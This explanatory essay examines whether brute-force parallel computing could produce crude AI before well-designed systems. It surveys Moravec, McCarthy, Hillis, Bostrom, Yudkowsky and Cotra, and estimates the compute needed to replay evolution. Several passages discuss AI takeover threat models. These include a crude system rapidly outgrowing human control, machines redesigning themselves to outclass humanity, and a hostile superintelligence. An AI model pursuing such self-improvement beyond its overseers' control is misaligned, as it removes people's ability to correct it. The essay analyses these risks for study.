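# Fast AI takeoff through brute-force parallel computing: could crude intelligence arrive before well-designed systems?

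## What is the brute-force argument?

The brute-force argument is that enough computing power, with many processors working in parallel, could produce a powerful but crude artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone understands intelligence well enough to design one. Brute force means getting a result by a simple general method and a great deal of calculation, with little built-in knowledge of the problem. On this view, the builders need only a procedure that will eventually find something that works and enough machines to run it to the end. Those who regard this route as a danger usually add that the crude system would soon far exceed human ability and would pursue ends its builders did not want.

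In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006), a researcher on AI risk at the Singularity Institute in Palo Alto, suggested asking for the minimum understanding that AI's builders need, rather than the minimum hardware, and expecting that minimum to fall as hardware improves. This claim is narrower than the popular belief that large computers are what makes AI possible, which he called "an extremely questionable assumption". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* is the subject of the online reading-group post *Superintelligence 27*, likewise holds that builders with more hardware are likely to need less understanding.

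Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Hardware can substitute for understanding, so that a crude method on enough computers matches a well-designed method on fewer.
2. Enough hardware for the crude method will exist.
3. That hardware will exist before the understanding does.
4. A fast takeoff, meaning a rapid climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it, will follow the crude system's arrival.
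5. The result will be a dangerous agent. An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about some outcome.

Each premise can fail while others hold. Hardware might substitute for understanding in principle, but require more computing power than any civilisation could supply. The hardware might arrive on schedule, but after a good design has already been found. A crude system might come first but improve slowly, because it already uses all the computing power its owners have. It might also be very capable without being an agent, for example a machine that answers hard questions and does nothing between them.

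The full argument needs all five premises, so moderate confidence in each leaves much less confidence in the whole. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the full argument about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). But the premises about takeoff and agency can be true or false separately. An agent that takes ten years to outgrow human control may still be dangerous, so showing that takeoff would not be fast does not rule out the danger.

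### Compute, training and takeoff

Compute is the amount of calculation used to build or run an AI system. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on decimal numbers. FLOPS, with a final S, measures speed in operations per second. A machine running at 10²⁰ FLOPS (1 followed by 20 zeros) performs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in five million seconds, or about 58 days. That total is roughly the size of the training run for Grok 4, the largest that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had on record in mid-2026. A person doing one sum a second would need more than a billion times the age of the universe to do as many.

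Numbers this large are easier to discuss in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. Two estimates that differ by three orders of magnitude differ by a factor of 1,000.

No single processor reaches such speeds. AI hardware relies on parallel processing, which means doing many calculations at once. This suits machine learning because the work of multiplying large tables of numbers splits easily into pieces. *Diminishing returns in machine learning part 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks parallel processing as the most important mechanism behind AI's improvement. Parallel processing also makes FLOPS an incomplete measure of a computer, since processors that share a job have to store data and pass it to one another. Jason Li's *Inference Performance Index*, a November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, therefore compares AI hardware by memory and communication between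 chips as well as raw speed.

Training is the computation that builds a model, and inference is the computation that runs it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides the largest developers' compute into training, inference and research. The distinction between training and inference matters for the brute-force argument because training compute limits whether anyone can build the system at all, while inference compute limits how many copies its owners can run and how fast.

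A method's algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it needs to reach a given level of performance. If one method reaches some score with a tenth of the compute another needs, it is ten times as efficient at that score, but not necessarily at a higher one.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom as using different ranges: minutes to days for "fast", months or years for "moderate", and decades or centuries for "slow". An intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, could make a takeoff fast. So could a hardware overhang, which is existing computing power that a newly found AI method could use at once.

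### Four things called brute force

People use "brute force" for four different procedures, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the rest.

An exhaustive search checks every possibility, or every one down to some depth, and picks the best. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Sutton (2019) recalls that many chess researchers dismissed the massive search that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They said "brute force" might have won this time but was not a general strategy. Sutton thinks they drew the wrong lesson, though they had a point about exhaustive search in the strict sense. If every step offers 30 choices, looking one step further takes 30 times as much computation, so 1,000 times the hardware adds only about two more steps. The program also needs a complete list of legal moves and a test for winning, and nobody has either for intelligence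 in general. Exhaustive search therefore bears on whether hardware can substitute for understanding (premise 1) only in closed domains with fixed rules, and it hardly bears on the other premises.

Blind evolutionary search instead takes a population of candidates, changes them at random, tests the results and keeps whatever does better. It has no information about which changes are likely to help, so only the test guides the search. Yudkowsky's extreme case of brute force is natural selection, which produced human intelligence through a vast amount of computation and no understanding. Because evolution has already produced general intelligence, the evolutionary version of the argument has strong support for premise 1. The dispute is then about how much compute a repeat would take (premise 2) and whether anyone will have that much before somebody finds a design (premise 3). Evolution also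 has some bearing on premise 5, since natural selection made animals that pursue food and safety, and an artificial search that rewarded survival might do the same.

General learning at large scale produces today's leading AI systems. A training program starts with a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and feeds it examples. It measures the error in the network's output, calculates which direction to change each number to reduce that error, and moves all the numbers slightly that way. It then repeats the process many times with more examples. Because these calculations guide each step, training needs far less compute than making random changes to the same network would.

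Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale with any amount of computation. He wants builders to supply only "meta-methods" that can find and capture the world's complexity, and to leave the finding to the machine. The builders understand the learning procedure quite well and the finished network much less, so whether this counts as building without understanding depends on which kind of understanding premise 3 is about. If it means knowledge of how the finished mind works, large-scale learning is a strong candidate for a brute-force route. If knowing how to make a good learner is enough, a success by this route is partly a success of design. Large-scale learning also bears on premises 1 and 2, where researchers can measure scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute.

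The remaining procedure is to run many copies of a system, or many attempts at a problem, at once. It assumes a working system already exists and uses the hardware for inference. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 of them give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Someone still has to recognise the success among the 99 or so failures, and if a program's chance is zero, no number of copies will help. So this kind of brute force supports premise 1 mainly for tasks whose answers are easy to check. It matters more for premise 4, because a project that has just built one crude human-level system might be able to run a thousand of them the same week.

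### Trading hardware against software

Economists draw an indifference curve through all the combinations of two goods that leave a buyer equally satisfied. *Superintelligence 27* applies the idea to computing, with hypothetical curves that join combinations of hardware and software that play the board game Go equally well. The worse the algorithms, the more hardware is needed to reach the same level of play.

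The simplest such curve has a one-line formula:

compute × algorithmic efficiency = constant

Take an invented case. A well-designed method needs 10²⁶ FLOP to produce a certain AI system. A crude method is 1,000 times less efficient, so it reaches the same result on 1,000 times the hardware, running for the same length of time. Setting the efficiency of the good design at 1, three of the points on the curve are these:

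| Method | Efficiency | Compute for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Well designed | 1 | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Partly improved | 1/100 | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Crude | 1/1,000 | 10²⁹ FLOP |

The hardware needed for human-level AI therefore depends on the quality of the software, and the human brain's capacity is not a fixed threshold. Forecasters often extend the trend in computing power until it meets an estimate of the brain's capacity, and expect human-level AI at about that date. AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated* (2015) criticises this habit with the example of Go, where a weak algorithm can compete with a strong one if it has significantly more hardware. By the same reasoning, human-level AI might need much more hardware than a brain, or much less, because its software could be worse or better than what evolution produced.

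Real curves may not be as well behaved as the formula. If a method is poor enough, as exhaustive search can be, the curve turns nearly vertical because the method needs more compute than people could ever build, and adding hardware is no longer a useful substitute for a better method. The formula also doesn't imply that 1,000 times the hardware makes a system 1,000 times as intelligent. It compares two routes to the same level of intelligence and doesn't measure how much higher the next level is. Yudkowsky doubted that a thousandfold increase in hardware would produce anything close to a thousandfold increase in effective intelligence. He pointed out that humans have only about three times as much brain as chimpanzees and six times as much prefrontal cortex, which suggested to him that software matters more than hardware. He also admitted that, without a way to do the calculation, doubt alone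 was not reliable.

Even if the curve does have the simple shape, it doesn't determine which kind of system arrives first. Suppose that, in the invented case, builders can afford 10²⁶ FLOP this year and know only the crude method. They already have enough hardware for the good design but haven't discovered it. If affordable compute grows tenfold every two years and methods don't improve, the crude method succeeds in six years. The crude system therefore comes first if someone discovers the good design in year ten, but not if the discovery comes in year four. The curve and the hardware forecast are the same in both cases. A person can therefore accept premises 1 and 2 and still reject the argument, because premise 3 is a claim about which point on the curve people will reach first.

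In practice, hardware and methods improve together. If efficiency in the example also rises tenfold every four years, it adds a quarter of an order of magnitude a year to the half that compute adds, and together they close the gap of three orders of magnitude in four years. The builders then reach the curve at the middle row of the table, with 100 times the compute they started with and a method ten times better than the crude one. Whether to call that brute force or design is largely a matter of taste, and I suspect the same is true of much of the disagreement about premise 3.

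The researcher Ajeya Cotra turned this race into a forecasting model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* explains that she first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, which fixes a starting point at the hardware-heavy end of the curve. She then estimated how quickly hardware would become cheaper and how far algorithms would improve. The model's main weakness is the starting point, an estimate that combined six biological comparisons and spread over more than 20 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, growing by a factor of 1,000 takes a little over four years, but growing by 20 orders of magnitude takes almost 29, even if nothing slows the growth. The comment calls the model a big step towards capturing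 what drives AI progress, but expresses doubt that it should make anyone much more certain about dates.

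## Who first proposed building intelligence without understanding it, and who objected?

Hans Moravec made an early and unusually complete version of the brute-force argument. In the 1970s he was a researcher at Stanford, trying to make a computer drive a vehicle by television camera. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1976, revised 1978) recounts that his program took several minutes to process each picture. He often needed tens of pictures to see whether a change had helped, so a single trial ran for hours. Some of his better ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so he couldn't reasonably try them. He came to believe that AI was short of computing power more than ideas.

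### Power before theory

Moravec put the shortage of computing power at a factor of 100,000 to a million. For one estimate, he assumed that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a whole picture of a million points (subtracting the local average brightness, for instance). The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He then divided this figure by about ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. For his other estimate, he counted 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off once a millisecond, and again found the brain to be about a million times more powerful than the computer.

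Moravec thought more computing power would help because crude designs are much easier to find than good ones. Suppose a machine involves 20 yes-or-no design choices. A designer would have to compare more than a million combinations to find the best one. Splitting the choices into four groups of five, and settling each group separately, leaves only 128 to compare, plus some planning. The result will probably be bulkier and less efficient than the best design, but it will exist much sooner. Moravec thought evolution worked this way, from amino acids up through proteins and cells to animals. Programmers routinely made a similar trade when they used interpreted Lisp, a convenient high-level language. A Lisp program took far less effort to write than one written by hand in machine code, but needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

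Moravec's favourite comparison was flight. He argued that birds had shown flight was possible, but that the theory of lift was easiest to work out once people had bad aeroplanes to experiment with, and that "with enough power anything will fly". He claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that only weak machines kept them out of use. On faster machines, researchers could test crude schemes against each other, improve the winners, and use the improved programs to help write the next ones. The early results would be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement". Moravec expected understanding to come after the first working machines. He also expected those machines to redesign themselves and outclass humanity, however benevolent people made them, and he regarded this as largely good news.

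The first version of the essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, is dated 12 May 1976 and ends with an attack on the "scientific snobbery" of colleagues who wanted to find the laws of intelligence before building anything. Moravec wondered what state space travel would be in if the rocket pioneers had first looked for universal laws of rocket construction.

One of those colleagues, John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, answered within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted the essay's conclusions in general and called its statement about known brute-force solutions "simply false". He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, which was a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that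 existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough.

McCarthy's best objection was that if Moravec had a brute-force method for vision, he could run it slowly and show that it worked. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 needed only 160,000 seconds, or not quite two days, to process one picture as thoroughly as the human visual system does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

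That objection seriously weakens the claim that the methods already existed, since a slow computer reaches the same answer as a fast one. Moravec still kept the sentence in his revised version. The objection does less harm to his wider case, because nobody gets a vision program right the first time, and a researcher who waits two days per picture will not try many variants. McCarthy himself allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase. He and Moravec disagreed partly about whether computing power could replace ideas or help researchers find them.

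Moravec repeatedly postponed his forecast. In the revised essay, he expected the cost of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that a million dollars would buy human-equivalent hardware. He supposed that software would keep pace because big computers are such good programming aids. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, later traced how the forecast slipped. His first version assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the 1970s, with no such effort in sight, he was predicting about 20 years. By the mid-1980s, he had moved the date to 2020 or 2030, this time for a 10,000-dollar machine. His estimate of the brain's speed had by then risen from one trillion operations a second to 10 trillion, and it later rose to 100 trillion. The computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million operations a second until around 1990, because laboratories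 used the falling price of chips to buy cheaper computers instead of faster ones.

### Could a large enough network begin to think?

Moravec had wanted to link a million processors. The inventor W. Daniel Hillis linked 65,536 in the Connection Machine, a computer he designed in the 1980s with AI in mind. *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (Hillis, 1988) discusses the possibility that thought might emerge from a large enough network of randomly connected artificial neurons, much as snowflakes emerge from the behaviour of water molecules. Hillis called this "a seductive idea" because it would let people construct intelligence without first understanding it, but he said it did not suggest a practical approach. A builder who knows only that intelligence is emergent still doesn't know how to build the system or why it would work.

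Hillis then asked how little a builder would need to know. One requirement was knowing how much information the machine had to store. Memory experiments suggested that people commit less than 100 bits a second to long-term memory. A 20-year-old who had learned at that rate for 16 hours a day and forgotten nothing would hold less than 50 billion bits. Hillis knew of no evidence for more than a few bits a second, which reduces the total to around a billion. He settled on 10⁹ bits of storage for an intelligent machine, give or take a factor of 100. That is about 125 megabytes, within a range of roughly one megabyte to 12 gigabytes. The estimate encouraged him as an engineer, though he found it distressing as a human being.

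Hillis's estimate of the speed required was more of a guess. He assumed that a mind has to consult large parts of its knowledge several times a second, and that it stores that knowledge at about 10 per cent efficiency. This gave 10¹¹ bits a second, at least a thousand times what ordinary computers of the time could read from memory. The Connection Machine could reach that rate, and Hillis admitted that the match was "not entirely coincidence".

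Hillis still thought that the key question was understanding, and that builders would probably need at least some of the principles. One of his examples was a simulation of evolution he had written, in which hundreds of thousands of small programs competed at sorting numbers. The better ones survived and produced offspring that mixed their parents' instructions, with occasional random changes. After tens of thousands of generations the simulation produced very efficient sorting programs, but he could not explain in detail how they worked. He added that if the simulation had failed, he would have had very little idea how to fix it.

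The example shows that a person can understand a search procedure without understanding what it finds. But sorting is an easy case for blind search, because a computer can instantly check whether a list is in order. Nobody had a test nearly as good for intelligence, and Hillis didn't claim to. He imagined an emergent system that people would still have to fill with human knowledge, much as they teach a child, and said he was moved more by hope than by the probability of success.

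Nearly thirty years later, in an October 2016 recording for Web of Stories titled *AI and why I built the Connection Machine*, he said that his computer had raised the number of artificial neurons perhaps 10,000-fold but was still short by a factor of a thousand or a million. He said that once other people built big enough machines and had enough data, neural networks worked with "pretty much" the algorithms that researchers had imagined in the 1950s and 1960s. His 1988 figures had implied that the Connection Machine was already about fast enough, so by his later account he had underestimated the hardware needed by a factor of at least a thousand.

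This is good testimony for the view that compute was the bottleneck, although it comes from a man who built computers. Hillis himself acknowledged a limit in Thiel's *Danny Hillis interview* (2016). He described pattern recognition as more or less solved for anyone with a big enough computer, but did not think it was all there is to intelligence.

### Borrowing the brain's methods

A random network is an extreme proposal. Someone could instead learn a few principles from the brain and leave the rest to hardware and experience, and this was the plan that Bostrom (1998) set out in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. He started with the hardware:

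10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits a signal ≈ 10¹⁷ operations a second

Bostrom treated the result as close to an upper limit, since the brain seems to contain a lot of redundancy. He took his lower figure, 10¹⁴, from Moravec, who scaled up the computing needed to imitate the retina. If processor speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the fastest supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI laboratories might have to wait up to ten years longer.

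For the software, Bostrom wanted "bottom-up" methods, in which a machine learns from cameras, microphones and contact with people instead of having its knowledge typed in. This needs the right learning rules and a suitable starting structure for the network. Bostrom thought two or three rules might be enough, and that the starting structure could be fairly simple because the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is so adaptable. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one area of cortex can learn another's job, each area probably did not need to evolve its own design, and engineers probably would not need to design each one separately. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain for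 this approach by about 2012.

Bostrom blamed AI's earlier failures on hardware. He said the computers of the 1970s had about as much power as an insect's brain and performed at about an insect's level. His hardware forecast came true almost on schedule. In a 2005 postscript, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which exceeded the lower estimate of the computing power required, but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. A supporter of brute force can reply that the true requirement was closer to the upper estimate, or that AI researchers did not have access to Blue Gene/L. Both replies are fair, but they make the hypothesis harder to test.

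The estimate also has a more basic gap. Bostrom, Moravec and Hillis all asked how fast a finished mind has to run, which is a question about inference, but training turned out to be the larger obstacle. If one of Bostrom's operations counts as one FLOP, a computer at his upper figure would need about 160 years to complete the training run of Grok 4.

Bostrom's software forecast was half right. Large networks that learn from experience did become the leading approach, without detailed knowledge of the brain. But he wrote that backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each connection in a network contributes to its errors, worked for up to a few thousand neurons and did not scale well. Today's largest models are trained with it. He had never claimed that success was likely by a given date. In 2008 he explained that he had been outlining a case, and that he put the chance of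 superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent.

### Yudkowsky's objection

By then the habit of looking for a way around understanding had begun to irritate Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, listed five proposals that he kept hearing:

1. Work out how many operations the brain performs each second, buy a supercomputer that matches it, and run the most advanced neural networks on it.
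2. Wait for the Internet to become so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it.
3. Program in a huge number of common-sense facts until intelligence emerges from them.
4. Scan the human brain in enough detail to duplicate its parts.
5. Get a really huge amount of computing power and evolve an AI, since natural selection produced the brain.

He argued that all of them let people believe they can build AI without knowing how intelligence works. He compared this belief to the idea of hitting the problem with "a really big rock". One acquaintance insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and arrive as soon as somebody spent the money.

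Yudkowsky argued that not knowing how a neural network solves a problem is a fact about people, and can't be part of the reason the network succeeds. Nor does it show that intelligence is impossible to understand. Stars, chemistry and life all looked impenetrable until scientists worked them out, and then things got much easier to do. Until people understand intelligence, he said, they have little right to expect their machines to work, because they can't explain the steps by which the machines are supposed to become intelligent. If the machines did work, people would still have no grounds for predicting a good outcome.

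He also called the belief that AI is possible without understanding "not necessarily false", and conceded that proposals 4 and 5 would eventually succeed, given enough time and resources. Evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. This concession matters more to the brute-force argument than anything else in the essay, because it means Yudkowsky accepted that hardware can in principle replace understanding (premise 1). He objected to the time and resources such plans would need, and to the state of mind they encourage. He made no such concession about the first proposal, yet large neural networks on very large computers came closest to working, even if nobody chose the size of the computer by counting the brain's operations.

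Several readers immediately objected. One pointed out that not every problem has to be "amenable to insight", and expected AI to require a lot of parameter tuning without anyone knowing why the final settings worked. Another thought AI would come from a researcher who had his insight only after writing 10,000 failed programs. A third said that serious researchers had already moved on to statistical learning, and that Yudkowsky was attacking popular misconceptions. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He liked statistical methods because their users can often say what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits.

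The most substantial reply came from a commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Robin, presumably the economist Robin Hanson, who was debating him publicly at length that month. The commenter wrote that some systems are just "a mass of details", and that anyone relying on future insights should ask how often such insights occur and how many AI would need. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether people will find them in reasonable time. He was right, but the brute-force argument depends on the second question, because an elegant theory of intelligence found in 2150 would not stop a crude system from arriving first.

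Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the point in a live debate in 2011, which appears in the same collection as Hanson's *Two Visions Of Heritage*. Yudkowsky said that AI depended on good methods and well-chosen people, not on throwing "warm computers at the problem". Hanson replied that innovation usually consists of a few good ideas and a great deal of detail. His view leaves more room for brute force, since a machine can work through details by trial and error. But Hanson himself concluded that if progress comes in many small pieces, no single project is likely to leap far ahead of the rest.

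Yudkowsky thought that people without deep understanding could build a dangerous AI, though he wanted deep insight behind a safe one. In his earlier chapter on global risk, he had written that the necessary understanding would fall as hardware improved. In a December 2008 contribution to the debate with Hanson, he described the "default case" of a rapid takeoff as a hostile or indifferent AI whose builders had only shallow insights.

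### The 2025 restatement

By 2025 AI systems worked, and Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares no longer presented understanding intelligence as a step AI builders had to complete first. In *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the idea that people must understand intelligence to produce it "doesn't hold water". They argue that AI has not needed much understanding so far. Engineers use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small corrections to reduce a network's errors, and they can do this without knowing what intelligence is. Natural selection also produced intelligence without any understanding of it.

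On the same site, *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* goes further, saying that efforts to understand intelligence ran into years of dead ends while efforts to "grow" AI succeeded. This is quite an admission from the person who wrote the 2008 essay. It is also the strongest support any of these writers give for premise 3, that sufficient hardware will exist before the understanding does.

The strength of the support depends on whether knowing how to make a good learner counts as understanding. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that experts may know a great deal about how to grow an AI. *"Obvious" Insights Take Time* adds that doing it well requires insights that can take decades to find, even if they look simple afterwards. Anyone who cites the 2025 pages as proof that hardware was enough leaves out this knowledge.

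*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* contrasts language models with older AI. The engineers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, could explain exactly what every number in their program meant. With a language model, even a small success in understanding it is notable. In 2024, researchers at the Transluce laboratory investigated why a small model ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.9. They found strong activity in parts of the network that also responded to dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed that activity, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky was delighted, but observed that the same fix would have been trivial in an ordinary five-line program.

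Yudkowsky and Soares still think that intelligence is probably understandable. The same human brain can chip a handaxe and design a nuclear reactor, which suggests that it uses some general principle and not a separate trick for every task. In 2008 they saw understanding that principle as both the sensible way to build AI and the only way to trust the result. They now make only the second claim. Their warning doesn't depend on intelligence being understandable, because a superintelligence that no human could ever understand might still kill everyone. In their view, the prospect of a science of intelligence matters mainly for what people should do after they stop racing to build a superintelligence, because it means that somebody could eventually work out how to build one safely.

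## How much computing would it take to evolve intelligence by blind search?

In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that evolving an AI might take a computer the size of the Moon. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, worked out a figure to see whether engineers could soon run an evolutionary search as powerful as the natural selection that produced humans.

### Counting neurons

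An evolutionary search needs a fitness function, the test that decides which candidates reproduce. Running that test usually takes more computation than the rest of the search. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that testing a candidate for intelligence means simulating its brain while it develops and learns, so they counted neurons rather than organisms. This excludes most life on Earth, including the around 5 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single-celled organisms) alive today, which have no neurons. It also excludes most of evolutionary history, because nervous systems are less than a billion years old.

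Most of the animals that do count are insects, with about 10¹⁹ alive at once. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, Shulman and Bostrom assumed every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiplied this by ten to cover birds, mammals, small crustaceans and everything else, for a total of 10²⁵. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ people with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, so humans had less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

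The computing power needed to simulate one neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Very simple models need about 1,000 FLOPS. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the cell's electrical behaviour realistically, needs 1.2 million. A multicompartmental model, which divides the neuron into many parts and simulates each one, needs 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. A model that treats groups of neurons as units might need only 1 to 10 FLOPS per neuron, 100 to 1,000 times less than the very simple models.

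Shulman and Bostrom then supposed that the computer replays a billion years of evolution in one year, so that everything runs a billion times faster than it did in nature:

10²⁵ neurons × FLOPS per neuron × 10⁹ = speed required

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, and multiplying the speed by that number gives the total amount of computation.

| Neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | Speed required (FLOPS) | Total over one year (FLOP) |
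|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Multicompartmental | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the required computing speed as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end should be 10³⁴, a thousand times higher. A lower end of 10³¹ would mean simulating each neuron with a thousandth of a FLOPS, or one arithmetic operation every 17 minutes, and all of their neuron models need more than that.

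The correction matters because they went on to compare the estimate with projected hardware speeds. The most powerful supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary hardware was improving tenfold every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds 15 orders of magnitude, which would bring a machine like K almost exactly to 10³¹ FLOPS. Reaching 10³⁴ would take another 20 years, and reaching 10⁴⁴ would take nearly 70 more after that.

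### How far short are today's machines?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting model includes an "evolution anchor", an estimate of all the computation that animals' neurons have performed since the first neurons appeared. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her calculation:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOPS per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

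Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had about as much computing power as a nematode, a tiny worm. Her estimate includes a hundred times as many animals as Shulman and Bostrom's includes insects, but with much smaller brains. Both calculations come to 10²⁵ operations a second for the whole animal kingdom if simulating a neuron takes 1 FLOPS. A billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so without her rounding Cotra's total would be 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, the same as the corrected low end in the table. The agreement depends on the 1 FLOPS assumption, because a more detailed neuron model would raise Shulman and Bostrom's figure by up to ten orders of magnitude.

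Cotra also had an anchor based on one human lifetime, which counts only what a single brain computes while a person grows up. At the speeds Bostrom proposed in 1998 (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second), one brain performs between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 20 years. Grok 4's training run used more than that, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's median was higher still, at about 10²⁸ FLOP. Engineers' first versions tend to be much less efficient than nature's, so a raw count of the brain's operations probably underestimates the requirement.

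Her lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart. A newborn's brain already has the structure and learning rules that evolution gave it. The lifetime anchor applies if builders can supply something nearly as good, and the evolution anchor applies if they have to search for it. The gap is therefore a rough estimate of how much more computing builders would need if they lacked the design and had to rely entirely on hardware to find it.

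Cotra's evolution anchor is 14 orders of magnitude above the compute used to train Grok 4. Newer models may have used several times more compute than Grok 4, but even ten times more would narrow the gap by only one order of magnitude.

A fairer test is to suppose that the owners of the largest computer used it only for this search. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the data centre of that name in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and can perform 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI still ranked it as the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026. At full speed, it would perform about 7 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. That figure is generous, because real programs never use a machine's full speed and most scientific simulations need more precision than 8-bit arithmetic provides. It is still 12 orders of magnitude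 below Cotra's anchor and 13 to 23 below the figures in the table.

Hardware has improved faster than Shulman and Bostrom's trend. Fourteen years at their pace would have produced a machine about 120 times as fast as K, but Colossus 2 is about 200,000 times as fast. They had partly allowed for this by expecting larger and more specialised machines to add a few orders of magnitude. The comparison also overstates the improvement because the figure for Colossus 2 uses less precise 8-bit arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a machine would reach 10³⁴ FLOPS in about 25 years and 10⁴⁴ in about 44.

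Growth in computing can't continue for that long by building more of the same hardware. Colossus 2's computing equipment draws 946 megawatts, and the site cost an estimated 35.8 billion dollars. With the same chips, even the least demanding version of the project, at 10³⁴ FLOPS, would use about 34,000 times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun. Chips would have to become about that many times more efficient before it could run on all of that sunlight. So premise 2 (that enough hardware will exist) looks false for a literal replay of evolution on any timescale that AI forecasters care about.

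### How much could engineers save?

Nobody would copy evolution literally, because natural selection was a very inefficient way to produce intelligence, which it didn't select for directly. Shulman and Bostrom point out that cleverer animals often need more energy or grow more slowly, and that cleverness does little for an animal that will probably be eaten before it has learned anything. Much of the selection pressure came from unrelated contests, such as the endless race between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, with a graded series of tests, and stop trying changes that never work.

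Shulman and Bostrom thought that such improvements would save many orders of magnitude, but they couldn't say whether the saving would be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". A saving of 5 would leave the least demanding version of the search about 8 orders of magnitude beyond Colossus 2, and a saving of 10 would leave it about 3 beyond. A saving of 25 would make even the most detailed version possible today. They doubted that the savings would be large enough, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from their numbers alone.

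Shorter tests are one way to reduce the computing required. The calculation counts every neuron throughout every animal's life, but a good test might need far less computing. Replacing 20 years of human life with a one-hour test would reduce the computing by about five orders of magnitude. But nearly all the neurons in the calculation belong to insects and other small animals. If the average insect lives for a month, a one-hour test reduces the computing by less than three orders of magnitude.

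Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. People often mention this saving, but it doesn't lower Shulman and Bostrom's estimate any further, because they start counting at the first nervous systems.

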